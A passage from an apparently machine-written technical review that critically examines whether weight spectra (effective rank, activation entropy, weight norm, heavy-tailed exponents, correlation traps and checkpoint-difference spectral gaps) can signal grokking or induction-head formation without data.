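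| Excluded loss has risen halfway | −1,026 |
| Output count for $W_{in}$ has fallen halfway | −862 |
| Effective rank of $W_{in}$ falls fastest | +905 |

The output count falls at about the same time as the excluded loss rises, as the network removes what it used for memorisation. Measuring the count requires test inputs, so it is not a data-free signal. A plausible explanation for the order is that the outputs first stop depending on some directions, and weight decay then gradually erases them. Effective rank would then lag because it still counts those directions while they remain in the weights. The timing comparison is approximate because it sets the halfway point of one curve against the steepest point of another.

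### Forcing the rank down early

To test whether low rank helps, Mehendale and Chopra wrote a weight matrix as a product $AB$ with inner dimension $r$, which limits its rank to $r$. But factoring a matrix changes how it trains even when $r$ is too large to limit the rank. In the fully connected networks, factoring without a rank limit moved generalisation from about step 12,500 to 1,700.

With a rank limit of 32, these networks generalised at about step 4,100. The limit seems to make generalisation three times as fast when they are compared with the ordinary network, but it makes generalisation about two and a half times slower than in the factorised network without a limit.

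The same control matters in the transformers, where factorising delays generalisation:

| Rank limit | $W_{in}$: successful runs | $W_{in}$: mean step | Embedding: successful runs | Embedding: mean step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary matrix | 5 of 5 | 10,500 | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| None, factorised | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
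| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | |

The means include only runs that generalised within 25,000 steps, so the low means are partly due to excluding slower runs. The finished solution needs about 13 directions of $W_{in}$ and 8 of the embedding. A rank limit of 16 therefore allows this solution but still makes it harder to find. Penalising the sum of the singular values had a similar effect in the fully connected networks. It lowered the effective rank before generalisation from 116 to 79 and delayed generalisation by 3,500 steps.

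These results count against the idea that low rank speeds up generalisation. They don't rule out a helpful fall in rank later in training, because a limit imposed from the start could prevent learning that the network needs to do early on. Testing this would require a further experiment that keeps the transformer's rank high during the transition. The fully connected networks come close to such a test. With stronger weight decay, their effective rank fell by only 0.5 per cent after generalisation and they still reached full test accuracy, so a large fall in effective rank isn't necessary in that architecture.

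### A late fall that depends on the optimiser

With the usual settings, the effective rank of the fully connected networks' first layer stays near 116 through generalisation, then falls to 104 by step 100,000. Most of the fall happens after test accuracy has reached 100 per cent. The rank falls because the strongest directions grow while the weaker half stay about the same size.

Mehendale and Chopra traced this growth to $\epsilon$, a tiny constant that the optimiser, AdamW, uses to prevent division by zero. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by $\sqrt{v} + \epsilon$, where $v$ tracks the recent squared gradients. Normally $\sqrt{v}$ is much larger than $\epsilon$, but late in this training the gradients are so small that $\epsilon$ is the larger term for at least 87 per cent of the weights. AdamW then acts like ordinary gradient descent with an effective learning rate of $10^{-3}/10^{-8}$,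 or 100,000.

They continued three networks from step 20,000 with different values of $\epsilon$. The final effective rank was 118 with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, 105 with the usual $10^{-8}$ and 95 with $10^{-9}$. Gradient descent with momentum, set to the same effective learning rate as the usual AdamW, gave 104. Every network kept 100 per cent test accuracy while its rank changed.

Weight decay had the opposite effect here to the one it had in the transformers. Without it, the late fall in rank was 15 per cent. Stronger decay restrained the growing directions and almost eliminated the fall.

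### The query matrix on brackets and commands

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) looked at the attention weights of models trained on two other tasks. In the Dyck task, a two-layer transformer trained on only 50 strings of brackets gives the nesting depth at each position in a string. In SCAN, a larger model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

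Xu measured the gap between the two largest singular values of a layer's query matrix, $\sigma_1 - \sigma_2$. The gap began at about 0.03 in both the Dyck and SCAN tasks and was still small when test accuracy first reached 95 per cent, at steps 600 to 1,400 for Dyck and 2,500 to 4,000 for SCAN. It then kept widening, to as much as 1.89 for Dyck and 0.62 for SCAN. Xu concludes that the gap results from weight decay acting on a network that has already generalised. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, however, the gap opened before the network generalised.

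The rule used to date generalisation matters here too. Elsewhere in the same study, Xu requires 98 per cent accuracy at three consecutive evaluations. For the same Dyck seeds and learning rate, that rule puts generalisation between steps 2,900 and 7,500, when the gap would have had much longer to widen. At the earlier dates, weight decay had left between a quarter and just over half of the initial random weights in the Dyck networks, and this remainder would help to hide a newly learned direction.

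The control networks had no weight decay. They neither generalised nor developed a large gap, so they can't show whether the gap depends on weight decay or on generalisation. A better control would be a network with the same weight decay that memorises without generalising.

Modular addition is also a poor guide to query matrices. Mehendale and Chopra found that $W_Q$ had a rank of 4 at the end of training in every transformer, whether or not it generalised. Their model answers only at the last position, which always holds an equals sign, so each of its four heads needs just one query vector, whatever the network has learned. An induction head has to form queries from many different tokens, so its query matrix isn't restricted in this way.

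Xu also tracked $\lVert W_Q W_K - W_K W_Q \rVert_F$, another quantity that can be computed without data. Its decline paused at or before generalisation in all six networks. But the pause came at step 600 in every Dyck run and step 1,500 in every SCAN run, even though the runs generalised at different times, so it looks more like an effect of the training schedule than a sign of approaching generalisation. Rotating the queries and keys together can also change the quantity, even though every attention score stays the same.

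### Entropy of activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, argue that a fall in entropy comes before generalisation and drives it. This seems to contradict the rank results, but their entropy describes activations rather than weights. They run the network on 512 training examples, collect the vectors that enter the output layer and compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of their covariance matrix. The normalised entropy is

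$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\ln d} \sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\lambda_k}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where $d$ is the length of each vector. It fell from about 0.78 to an average of 0.609 at generalisation. With $d = 128$, this is equivalent to going from 44 equally used directions to 19.

Activations can narrow in this way even if the rank of the weights that produce them does not change. If all the inputs to a full-rank matrix lie in a plane, its outputs do too.

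In ten transformers that learned addition modulo 97, entropy dropped sharply about 1,020 steps before test accuracy reached 99 per cent. Accuracy could already have been rising when entropy dropped. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers were already at about 60 per cent accuracy some 900 steps before they reached 95 per cent, so the two sets of timings are compatible.

The proposed threshold of 0.609 is less convincing. Truong and colleagues report that entropy crosses it before generalisation in every run, but the threshold is an average of the entropy values at generalisation, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. If entropy falls steadily, as they describe, the run with a value of 0.654 had not yet reached the threshold when it generalised.

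They also fitted a formula that predicts the remaining time from the distance to the threshold. Its average error was about 4 per cent just before generalisation, with an uncertainty of about 6,000 steps for an individual run. All ten networks used to fit the formula generalised. In a fully connected network that learned addition modulo 41, entropy fell to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, so low entropy does not guarantee generalisation. Architecture alone can't explain this failure, because Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected networks did generalise.

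The causal argument rests on an intervention. At every training step, Truong and colleagues mixed 10 per cent of another example's activations into each example's own:

$$\tilde{z}_i = 0.9\, z_i + 0.1\, z_{\sigma(i)},$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is the other example. This delayed generalisation from step 14,360 to 19,420 on average. They then repeated the experiment with the weight norm rescaled to match the ordinary runs. Generalisation came even later, at step 22,664, in the 28 of 30 networks that reached it. A difference in weight norm therefore can't explain the delay.

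This result doesn't show that entropy explains the slower learning. For unrelated examples, mixing multiplies the covariance matrix by about $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, which shrinks every eigenvalue by the same proportion and leaves the normalised entropy unchanged. The intervention can therefore affect entropy only by changing what the network learns. The output layer must also identify one sum from a blend of two, which could slow learning for reasons other than entropy. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such side effects. A useful comparison would be an equally disruptive intervention that slows learning without changing how entropy normally evolves during training.

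The paper describes mixing as preventing entropy from falling below the threshold, yet all ten mixed networks in the first experiment generalised. If both are true, crossing the threshold is not necessary for generalisation. If entropy did eventually cross it, mixing delayed both the crossing and generalisation, and we still don't know which one caused the other.

The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Activations could concentrate in fewer directions as the network starts to generalise, and weight decay could remove the unused directions from the weights later. Truong and colleagues propose measuring both spectra in the same runs, which would test this order. They also describe earlier work by DeMoss and colleagues, who induced grokking by penalising the spectral entropy of the weights. That result is harder to reconcile with the rank limits and the singular-value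 penalty, both of which delayed generalisation. A direct comparison would have to apply both kinds of penalty to the same network.

### Weight norm as a cause

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* shares three authors with the entropy study but makes weight norm the main control on timing. Its experiment used a fully connected network that learned addition modulo 59. After the network had memorised its data, the researchers rescaled all the weights at every step to hold the total norm at $\rho$ times its usual value at generalisation. The time to generalise, $T$, followed

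$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho}$$

for values of $\rho$ from 0.85 to about 1.25. Holding the norm 10 per cent higher therefore roughly doubled the wait. The median time was 1,492 steps at $\rho = 0.85$, 4,077 at 1 and 27,925 at 1.3. Rescaling at $\rho = 1$ caused no delay, so the act of rescaling was not responsible. Rescaling once and then letting the norm recover changed the time by only about 15 per cent.

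This is stronger causal evidence than the mixing experiment because the researchers set the norm directly. Holding it at different levels changed the wait before grokking 19-fold, an effect that rank measures can miss because they ignore scale.

The result is compatible with the norm control in the entropy study, because neither experiment shows that only one variable matters. Matching the norms showed that norm could not account for the delay from mixing, and the later experiment showed that changing the norm has a large effect of its own.

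Norm doesn't control the timing of grokking in every network, though. In a transformer with layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights high or low changed the timing by at most about a factor of two. The exponential relationship returned when the researchers removed the normalisation. Pythia has layer normalisation, so its total weight norm is unlikely to control timing in the same way. Weight decay isn't always needed either. Mehendale and Chopra's fully connected networks generalised at about step 12,700 with or without the usual weight decay.

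In the transformers, weight decay shrinks the initial weights, removes what the network used for memorisation and lowers the rank. These changes can therefore occur together without any one of them causing the others, and rank can fall as the network generalises without contributing to generalisation.

In the thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) goes beyond small arithmetic tasks and tracks the singular values and vectors of weights in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. Yunis argues that low-rank dynamics connect grokking with memorisation and regularisation more generally. If so, falling rank is too widespread to identify a particular circuit.

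Weight decay removes 63 per cent of a weight's initial size in the first 1,000 training steps of the modular-addition transformers. It is too weak in Pythia to explain an early drop in rank, so a drop while Pythia's induction heads are forming would need a different explanation, such as the growth of new directions.

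## Heavy-tailed exponents across training

The heavy-tailed exponent, alpha ($\alpha$), depends only on the largest eigenvalues of a weight matrix, where strongly learned directions should appear. Some developers already use it to check training without needing data. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a Polish language model, describes tracking alpha across checkpoints from preference training to find over- or under-trained layers. *AlphaDecay* (2025) uses it to set the weight decay for each module. Alpha changes a lot during training, but it reflects the general state of a layer and gives almost no information about which circuit has formed.

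### Fitting the tail

The fit uses the eigenvalues of $W^TW/N$, where $W$ is an $N \times M$ weight matrix with $N \ge M$. These are the squared singular values of $W$ divided by $N$. Above some cut-off $\lambda_{min}$, their density should follow a power law:

$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}.$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means that the density falls more slowly, so the tail is heavier. If $n$ eigenvalues lie at or above the cut-off, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

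$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln(\lambda_i / \lambda_{min})}.$$

The fraction is essentially the Hill estimate, a standard measure of heavy tails. For eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a cut-off of 1, the logarithms add up to 4.16, so $\alpha$ is $1 + 4/4.16$, or 1.96. Moving the cut-off to 2 drops the smallest eigenvalue and raises $\alpha$ to 2.44.

WeightWatcher, an open-source program that several of these studies use, fits $\alpha$ for many possible cut-offs and keeps the cut-off with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. But two quite different cut-offs can fit almost equally well, as *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) shows for a layer of an image classifier.

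The formula gives a value for $\alpha$ whether or not the tail is a power law, so researchers also need to test the fit. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checks that a power law explains the tail significantly better than an exponential does. This comparison does not rule out other distributions, such as the log-normal, which can be indistinguishable from a power law in practice (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025, *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*).

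### What the values are supposed to mean

The usual interpretation of $\alpha$ comes from Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. They argue that training builds up correlations between weights, which give a well-trained layer a heavy-tailed spectrum. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) summarises the six phases a layer can go through in this theory. The spectrum first looks random, then a few eigenvalues begin to leave the random bulk and later become separate spikes. Next the bulk starts to decay, and then the spectrum becomes heavy-tailed. In the last phase, which not every layer reaches, the rank collapses and the layer loses most of its information.

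| Value of $\alpha$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| above about 6 | close to random; the layer has learned little |
| 2 to 6 | heavy-tailed; the layer has learned useful correlations |
| about 2 | ideal |
| below 2 | very heavy-tailed; the layer is overfitted |

The boundaries come from an analogy with random matrices whose entries follow a Pareto distribution. If the density of the entries falls as $x^{-(\mu+1)}$, then $\alpha = \mu/2 + 1$ in a very large matrix. An $\alpha$ of 2 corresponds to $\mu = 2$, below which the variance of the entries is infinite. Martin and Hinrichs found that values of $\alpha$ above 6 were uninformative in matrices of realistic size because too little of the tail remained to measure. They compare only the spectra, since the entries of trained weight matrices don't follow a Pareto distribution.

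Martin and Hinrichs also tried to derive the use of $\alpha$ from statistical mechanics. Their semi-empirical theory takes a trained layer as a "teacher", averages over random "student" layers with similar spectra, and estimates how much the layer contributes to the network's accuracy. It gives a second condition for an ideal layer, that the eigenvalues in the tail multiply to 1. In a small three-layer network and a number of large pretrained models, this condition held best when $\alpha$ was close to 2. The theory doesn't require the best layers to have an $\alpha$ of 2, a value that comes from observation.

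Most observations are of finished models. Martin and Hinrichs report that $\alpha$ lies between 2 and 6 in 80 to 90 per cent of the layers of large, well-trained networks. It was in this range in every layer of the language model Falcon-40B, but above 6 in many layers of Llama-65B. They suggest that the other layers in Llama-65B had to compensate for these, but they tested this only on a small network.

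The evidence that the phases occur in sequence can be weaker than the name suggests. Hodgkinson and colleagues illustrate them with finished copies of a small image classifier trained with different batch sizes, rather than with checkpoints from one run. Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size also affects when induction heads form. Comparing runs with different batch sizes could therefore show a correlation between $\alpha$ and induction even if neither affected the other.

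### Heavy tails from structure alone

Hodgkinson and colleagues derive heavy tails in another way. The eigenvalues of an unstructured random matrix "repel" one another, meaning that two of them are unlikely to be very close together. In their model, the joint density of $N$ eigenvalues contains the factor

$$\prod_{i<j} |\lambda_i - \lambda_j|^{\kappa/N},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the repulsion. When $\kappa$ is very large, the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. As $\kappa$ gets smaller, the tail gets heavier, although the entries of the matrix need not be heavy-tailed at all.

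Eigenvalues repel each other less when the matrix has more structure. For a symmetric matrix with no other structure, $\kappa$ equals the number of rows. If the matrix consists of separate blocks along the diagonal, eigenvalues from different blocks don't repel each other, and $\kappa$ falls to about the size of one block. For a diagonal matrix, $\kappa$ is zero.

Many kinds of structure can therefore produce a heavy tail, so it is poor evidence for any particular mechanism. The model also predicts that the tail of a weight matrix's spectrum is a power law cut off by an exponential. Such a tail has no single slope, so the fitted $\alpha$ would depend on which part is fitted. Hodgkinson and colleagues consider it premature to link their parameters precisely to how well a network generalises.

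### Pythia's weights leave the Gaussian shape

The AI safety company Conjecture examined Pythia models with 19 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023) covers both the individual weights and the singular values, which did not always change together:

| Matrices | Distribution of individual weights | Singular values |
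|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | leaves the Gaussian shape within a few thousand steps | close to a power law by the first checkpoint after step 0, then fairly stable |
| Query, key and value | leaves it suddenly at about step 20,000 | large outliers in some layers, still developing late in training |
| Attention output | stays mostly Gaussian | stay close to those of a random matrix |

Neither kind of change is a good indicator of when induction heads form. Induction heads first appear in Pythia-1B between steps 512 and 1,000, long before the spectra of the query, key and value weights change shape. The feed-forward spectra do change by step 1,000, but induction heads are attention heads, and checkpoints 1,000 steps apart can't show whether the spectra changed before the heads appeared. The shift near step 20,000 must have a cause other than the end of learning-rate warm-up, which Conjecture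 suspected it might mark, because Pythia's warm-up ended at step 1,430.

Conjecture plotted the spectra but did not fit $\alpha$ to them. It also combined all the heads in each layer. The layers that developed outliers varied between model sizes, and Conjecture did not check whether those layers contained induction heads.

Conjecture also listed the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest singular directions in the feed-forward layers and OV circuits. These lists matched the final ones only late in training. The singular directions can therefore keep changing while the spectrum's shape stays stable, and $\alpha$ doesn't capture these changes because it depends only on the shape.

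A single weight can also affect the tail without any learned correlations, because a large enough weight produces a large singular value on its own. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) reports that Pythia-70M had an isolated weight nearly 10 times as large as the 99th percentile by step 5,000, and that the largest was 14 times as large by the end of training.

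### Using alpha to decide when to stop

He and colleagues tracked $\alpha$ in three transformers of 10 to 19 million parameters as the models learned to translate English into Chinese. They chose the value matrix in the first layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the English sentence, because its tail was the heaviest and changed the most smoothly. In the largest model, the matrix's $\alpha$ was 9.92 after the first pass through the data, 2.44 after 50 passes and 3.13 after 200.

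The team proposed to stop training when the tail fits a power law best. They fixed the cut-off at 0.1 and compared the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance $d$ with a threshold that depends on the number of eigenvalues in the tail:

$$d^* = \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Training should stop when $d^* - d$ is greatest, which was at epochs 100, 100 and 50 in the three models. Stopping there left the loss 1.5, 1.4 and 3.9 per cent higher than at epoch 205.

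This could save computing time, but it doesn't support the claim that the model generalises best at that point, since the loss was lower at the end. The maximum can also be identified only after training has passed it. Because $d^*$ rises when fewer eigenvalues exceed the cut-off, a rise could reflect a shrinking tail rather than a better fit. The threshold also assumes that the eigenvalues are independent, but eigenvalue repulsion makes them dependent.

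For circuit detection, the most useful part of the study is its choice of a first-layer matrix. Ordinary induction heads can't form in that layer, so the exponent can fall from 9.92 to 2.44 without them.

### Generalisation that collapses late

Prakash and Martin measured $\alpha$ in networks that they kept training long after generalisation. They trained one of these, a three-layer fully connected network, for 10 million steps without weight decay on only 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps, then fell to about 50 per cent while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this collapse "anti-grokking".

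They found a similar collapse in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. Its test accuracy averaged 97 per cent while it generalised and 68 per cent after the collapse. The paper's abstract describes both networks as falling to chance, but chance would be 10 per cent for the digits and less than 1 per cent for addition.

| Average $\alpha$ | Before generalisation | While generalising | After the collapse |
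|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| MNIST, both layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition, all matrices | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

In the MNIST network, $\alpha$ fell throughout training and clearly separated the three phases. This matters because the network has perfect training accuracy but misclassifies many test images both before it generalises and after the collapse. The weight norm and three other measures from earlier work on grokking did not clearly identify the collapse.

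The values fit the theory less neatly than Prakash and Martin suggest. They describe the average $\alpha$ at peak accuracy as about 2, but it was 2.9 in the MNIST network. They also call $\alpha$ an early warning of the collapse, although they report that it dropped below 2 just after test accuracy had fallen sharply.

With a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy fell only slightly after its peak and then held steady, and the average $\alpha$ levelled off near 2. Whether this network collapses late in training, and how severely, therefore depends on the training settings.

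### Correlation traps

Prakash and Martin's main sign of the collapse is a different quantity, which they call a correlation trap. This is an eigenvalue that still lies well above the Marchenko–Pastur range after they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix.

Since a trap survives shuffling, it must come from the values of the weights rather than their arrangement. One possible cause is a few very large weights. The first layer of the collapsed MNIST network contained a weight of −14.8, far outside the earlier range. Another is a shift in the average weight. For this 200 by 784 layer, the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi implies that an average of only a tenth of the standard deviation would be enough to produce a trap.

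The MNIST network had no traps before the collapse. After it, the network averaged 7.5 in the first layer and one in the second. The first layer's strongest input direction changed from noise to a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and then to a shape like the digit 8. Prakash and Martin conclude that the network had memorised typical training images and was confusing other digits with them.

However, traps are not a reliable sign of serious damage. The network with weight decay also gained one in its second layer, but it kept most of its accuracy. Martin and Hinrichs note that a shift in the average weight can be harmless, and they don't claim that every trap reduces generalisation. Prakash and Martin mention traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, along with many layers whose $\alpha$ is below 2. They suggest that these could cause unpredictable problems but don't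 show that they do.

### Why the fit fails in modular addition

In modular addition, $\alpha$ was about 4 both before the network generalised and after it collapsed, so it didn't distinguish these states. The number of traps did, since it was zero before the collapse and averaged 4.9 per matrix after it.

The fit is unreliable here because the spectra lack the expected shape, a bulk with a power-law tail. In the embedding matrix, the whole spectrum looked like a power law with a slope much shallower than 2, and the program fitted a steeper slope to the tail alone. At peak accuracy, the tail fit was good, with an $\alpha$ near 2, but many of the network's matrices had only one or a few very large eigenvalues rather than a proper tail. After the collapse, traps and a partial loss of rank distorted the spectra further, and Prakash and Martin warn that $\alpha$ may be unreliable in that phase.

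The circuit helps explain the few large eigenvalues. This network mainly used three frequencies, which span six directions. At peak accuracy, those directions held 89 per cent of the embedding's energy. A clean solution to this task therefore has only a few strong directions, too few to form a heavy tail.

The circuit was still present after $\alpha$ returned to about 4, but Prakash and Martin had to run the network to find this out. After the collapse, the same three frequencies still dominated the logits, and on average the network still gave the right answer the highest score.

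### Too few values in a head, too little change in a layer

To detect an induction head, $\alpha$ would have to respond to a change in a single head. A head in Pythia-160M has only 64 nonzero singular values, and one in Pythia-1.4B has 128. If a quarter of the 64 belong to the tail, the fit uses 16 points. For independent values, the standard error of $\alpha$ is about

$$\frac{\alpha - 1}{\sqrt{n}},$$

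which is 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 3. Eigenvalues are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but choosing the cut-off from the same few points adds further uncertainty.

Suppose the head then learns one strong direction, which triples the head's largest singular value. The corresponding eigenvalue grows ninefold, which adds $\ln 9$, or 2.2, to the sum of logarithms. With the cut-off fixed, $\alpha$ falls from 3 to 2.57, a drop of less than one standard error. The stable rank is far more sensitive to such a change.

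Fitting all the heads in a layer together gives more data points but makes a change in one head hard to detect. With 768 singular values and a quarter of them in the tail, the standard error of $\alpha$ is only 0.14, but tripling one singular value lowers $\alpha$ by even less, from 3 to 2.96. Even a larger drop in $\alpha$ would not show which head was responsible.

An induction circuit can also form without a heavy tail. In the small model of Muşat and colleagues, each part of the circuit is a block of equal singular values that grow together. Every logarithm in the formula for $\alpha$ is then zero, so the estimate is infinite however strong the circuit becomes. Real text is less uniform than that model's training data, and training on it may well produce heavier tails. But these tails would reflect both how often different tokens occur and the mechanism that handles them.

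A literature search found no study that relates $\alpha$ to when induction heads form. The retrained Pythia-160M has enough early checkpoints to test this relationship directly, by comparing $\alpha$ in layers that gain induction heads with $\alpha$ in layers that don't. The first layer would be a useful control.

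## Spectra of the changes between checkpoints

The heavy-tailed exponent and the rank measures describe a whole weight matrix, including whatever remains of its random starting values. Subtracting one checkpoint from the next leaves only what training changed between them. In a series of papers from 2026, Yongzhong Xu tracks the spectrum of these differences and reports that it changes before every case of grokking in the main study, *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026). The evidence that the change is specific to generalisation is much weaker than this result suggests, and no evidence yet connects the change to induction heads.

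### From checkpoints to a gap

The method needs only saved weights, so it gives a data-free signal:

1. Flatten the weights of each checkpoint, or only the attention weights, into one long vector $\theta_t$ of $p$ numbers.
2. Subtract successive vectors to get the differences $\delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$.
3. Take $W$ successive differences, usually about ten, and compute the inner product of every pair, $G_{ij} = \delta_i \cdot \delta_j$.
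4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_W$ of this small matrix. Their square roots are the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix that has the differences as its rows.
5. Record the gap between two neighbouring values, either as a difference, $\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}$, or as a ratio, $\sigma_k / \sigma_{k+1}$.
6. Move the window along by one checkpoint and repeat.

Suppose a window holds three differences of length 1. If they all point the same way, the eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0. If they are at right angles to each other, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1. If two point the same way and the third is at right angles to them, the eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0. The gap $\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$ is 0 in the first two cases and 1 in the third, so it closes both when the updates merge into one direction and when they spread out evenly.

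These spectra take little compute to calculate. With $W = 10$, each new window needs ten new inner products of length $p$, which take roughly as much arithmetic as running the model on ten tokens, and finding the eigenvalues of a 10 by 10 matrix adds almost nothing. Storing eleven full checkpoints is more demanding, so Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, also tested random projections that shrink each difference to $10W$ numbers. The average error in the ratio was 7.4 per cent for a model with 51 million parameters and 5.7 per cent for GPT-2. But the ratio Xu tracks in GPT-2 averages only about 1.08, so an error of that size could hide most of the signal.

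### Opening and closing

Xu's theory relies on a standard bound by Davis and Kahan. When the small matrix changes by $\Delta G$ from one window to the next, its leading $k$ directions rotate by an angle $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\lVert \Delta G \rVert_F}{\lambda_k - \lambda_{k+1}}.$$

Strong directions can mix with weaker ones when the gap is small, but stay stable when it is large. Xu therefore expects the gap to close when a network reorganises and to open when it gains a new stable direction. Either change can count as support for the theory, and the experiments show both. The table also includes a later test on a small fully connected network, from *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026), and two language models that don't grok.

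| Experiment | Gap | Window | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, weights of a one-layer transformer | $\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$ | none | closes 4- to 8-fold by grokking |
| Modular arithmetic, updates of a two-layer transformer | $\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$ | 10 | closes 15- to 110-fold by grokking |
| Dyck, updates | $\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$ | 3 | closes 5- to 48-fold by grokking |
| SCAN, updates | $\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$ | 5 | closes 31- to 50-fold by grokking |
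| Dyck and SCAN, query weights | $\sigma_1 / \sigma_2$ | none | opens, mostly after grokking |
| Modular addition, updates of a fully connected network | $\lambda_2 / \lambda_3$ | 20 | opens after grokking |
| 51-million-parameter language model, updates | $\sigma_2 / \sigma_3$ | 10 | opens, levels off, then closes |
| GPT-2, updates | $\sigma_3 / \sigma_4$ | 10 | falls when the training data change |

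Whether a gap opens or closes can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In one run of the fully connected network, $\lambda_2$ fell from 0.54 at epoch 100 to 0.0026 at epoch 300, and $\lambda_3$ fell from 0.020 to 0.0000084. Their difference shrank 200-fold, while their ratio rose from 27 to about 310. In the matching control, which didn't generalise, the difference was below 0.001 by epoch 300, so the measure Xu uses for transformers would have been even smaller there.

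The difference $\lambda_2 - \lambda_3$ scales with the square of the updates' length, so halving every update cuts it to a quarter. Shrinking the updates to about a sixth of their length, without changing their directions, would produce a 40-fold decline.

### Twenty-four out of twenty-four

Xu reports that gap changes precede grokking in 24 of 24 runs with weight decay and appear in 1 of 24 without, across models from 150,000 to 124 million parameters. The largest model in the 24 grokking runs, however, has only about 1.5 million parameters. Three of these runs are on Dyck, three on SCAN, 12 on single arithmetic operations and six on two or three operations at once. The larger models are language models, on which Xu did not run this test.

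Most of the evidence also only weakly supports the claim that the gap narrows before grokking. For the updates, Xu compares the gap early in training with the gap at the step where the network groks, which shows that the gap had narrowed by then but not how long before. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, however, cites leads of 600 to 1,700 steps from companion work. The gap also narrowed in the Dyck and SCAN controls, though more gradually, so the result depends on how sharp a fall has to be to count.

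The papers give conflicting accounts of the one exception. The main paper describes it as a network without weight decay that learned $x^2 + y^2$ unusually late, but it also reports that no control without weight decay grokked and that the test had no false positives. The April follow-up, *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026), reports the exception for an operation the network didn't learn. A third paper gives the count without weight decay as 0 of 24.

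The follow-up covers 36 single-task conditions:

| Operations | Weight decay | Generalised within 5,000 steps | Gap decline detected | Average decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$, $a-b$, $ab$, $a^2+b^2$ | 1.0 | yes | 12 of 12 | 40-fold |
| the same four | 0 | no | 0 of 12 | 1.2-fold |
| $a^2+ab+b^2$, $a^3+ab$ | 1.0 | no | 1 of 6 | 1.5-fold |
| the same two | 0 | no | 0 of 6 | 1.1-fold |

Its 12 successful runs are probably the same ones as in the main paper. They use the same operations, random seeds and type of network, and show the same range and average decline, though the stated window is 20 instead of 10. The useful addition is the six runs that had weight decay and still failed to generalise.

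### Weight decay or generalisation

As in Xu's study of query matrices, none of the controls in the main paper had weight decay, while all the grokking runs did. That matters because weight decay can close the gap by itself. AdamW's update has two parts,

$$\delta = \delta_{\text{gradient}} - \eta\,\omega\,\theta,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\omega$ the weight decay. The weights change slowly, so the second part points in nearly the same direction at every step. Once the gradient part fades, successive updates line up, and $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ both approach zero. A network without weight decay has no such part.

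Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, measured how much the gradient and weight decay each contributed to the update along the leading direction. Before grokking, the gradient supplied 98 per cent of the update's squared size on Dyck and 89 per cent on SCAN. At grokking, it supplied 5 per cent on Dyck and 0.2 per cent on SCAN, so by then the update along this direction mostly shrank the weights. A Dyck network that had generalised still had 97 per cent test accuracy after Xu continued training it without weight decay, so it didn't need further shrinkage to keep what it had learned.

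Weight decay alone doesn't usually produce the signal, which appeared in only one of the six failed runs with weight decay. If the gap were unrelated to generalisation, a split as uneven as 12 of 12 against 1 of 6 would arise by chance about 1 time in 1,400. But six runs are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms precisely, and it could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to 64 per cent. The comparison is also confounded because the two groups were trained on different operations. The single alarm among the failed runs came at step 41,700, well after the 5,000 steps Xu allowed for grokking, so it would be correct if that network generalised late.

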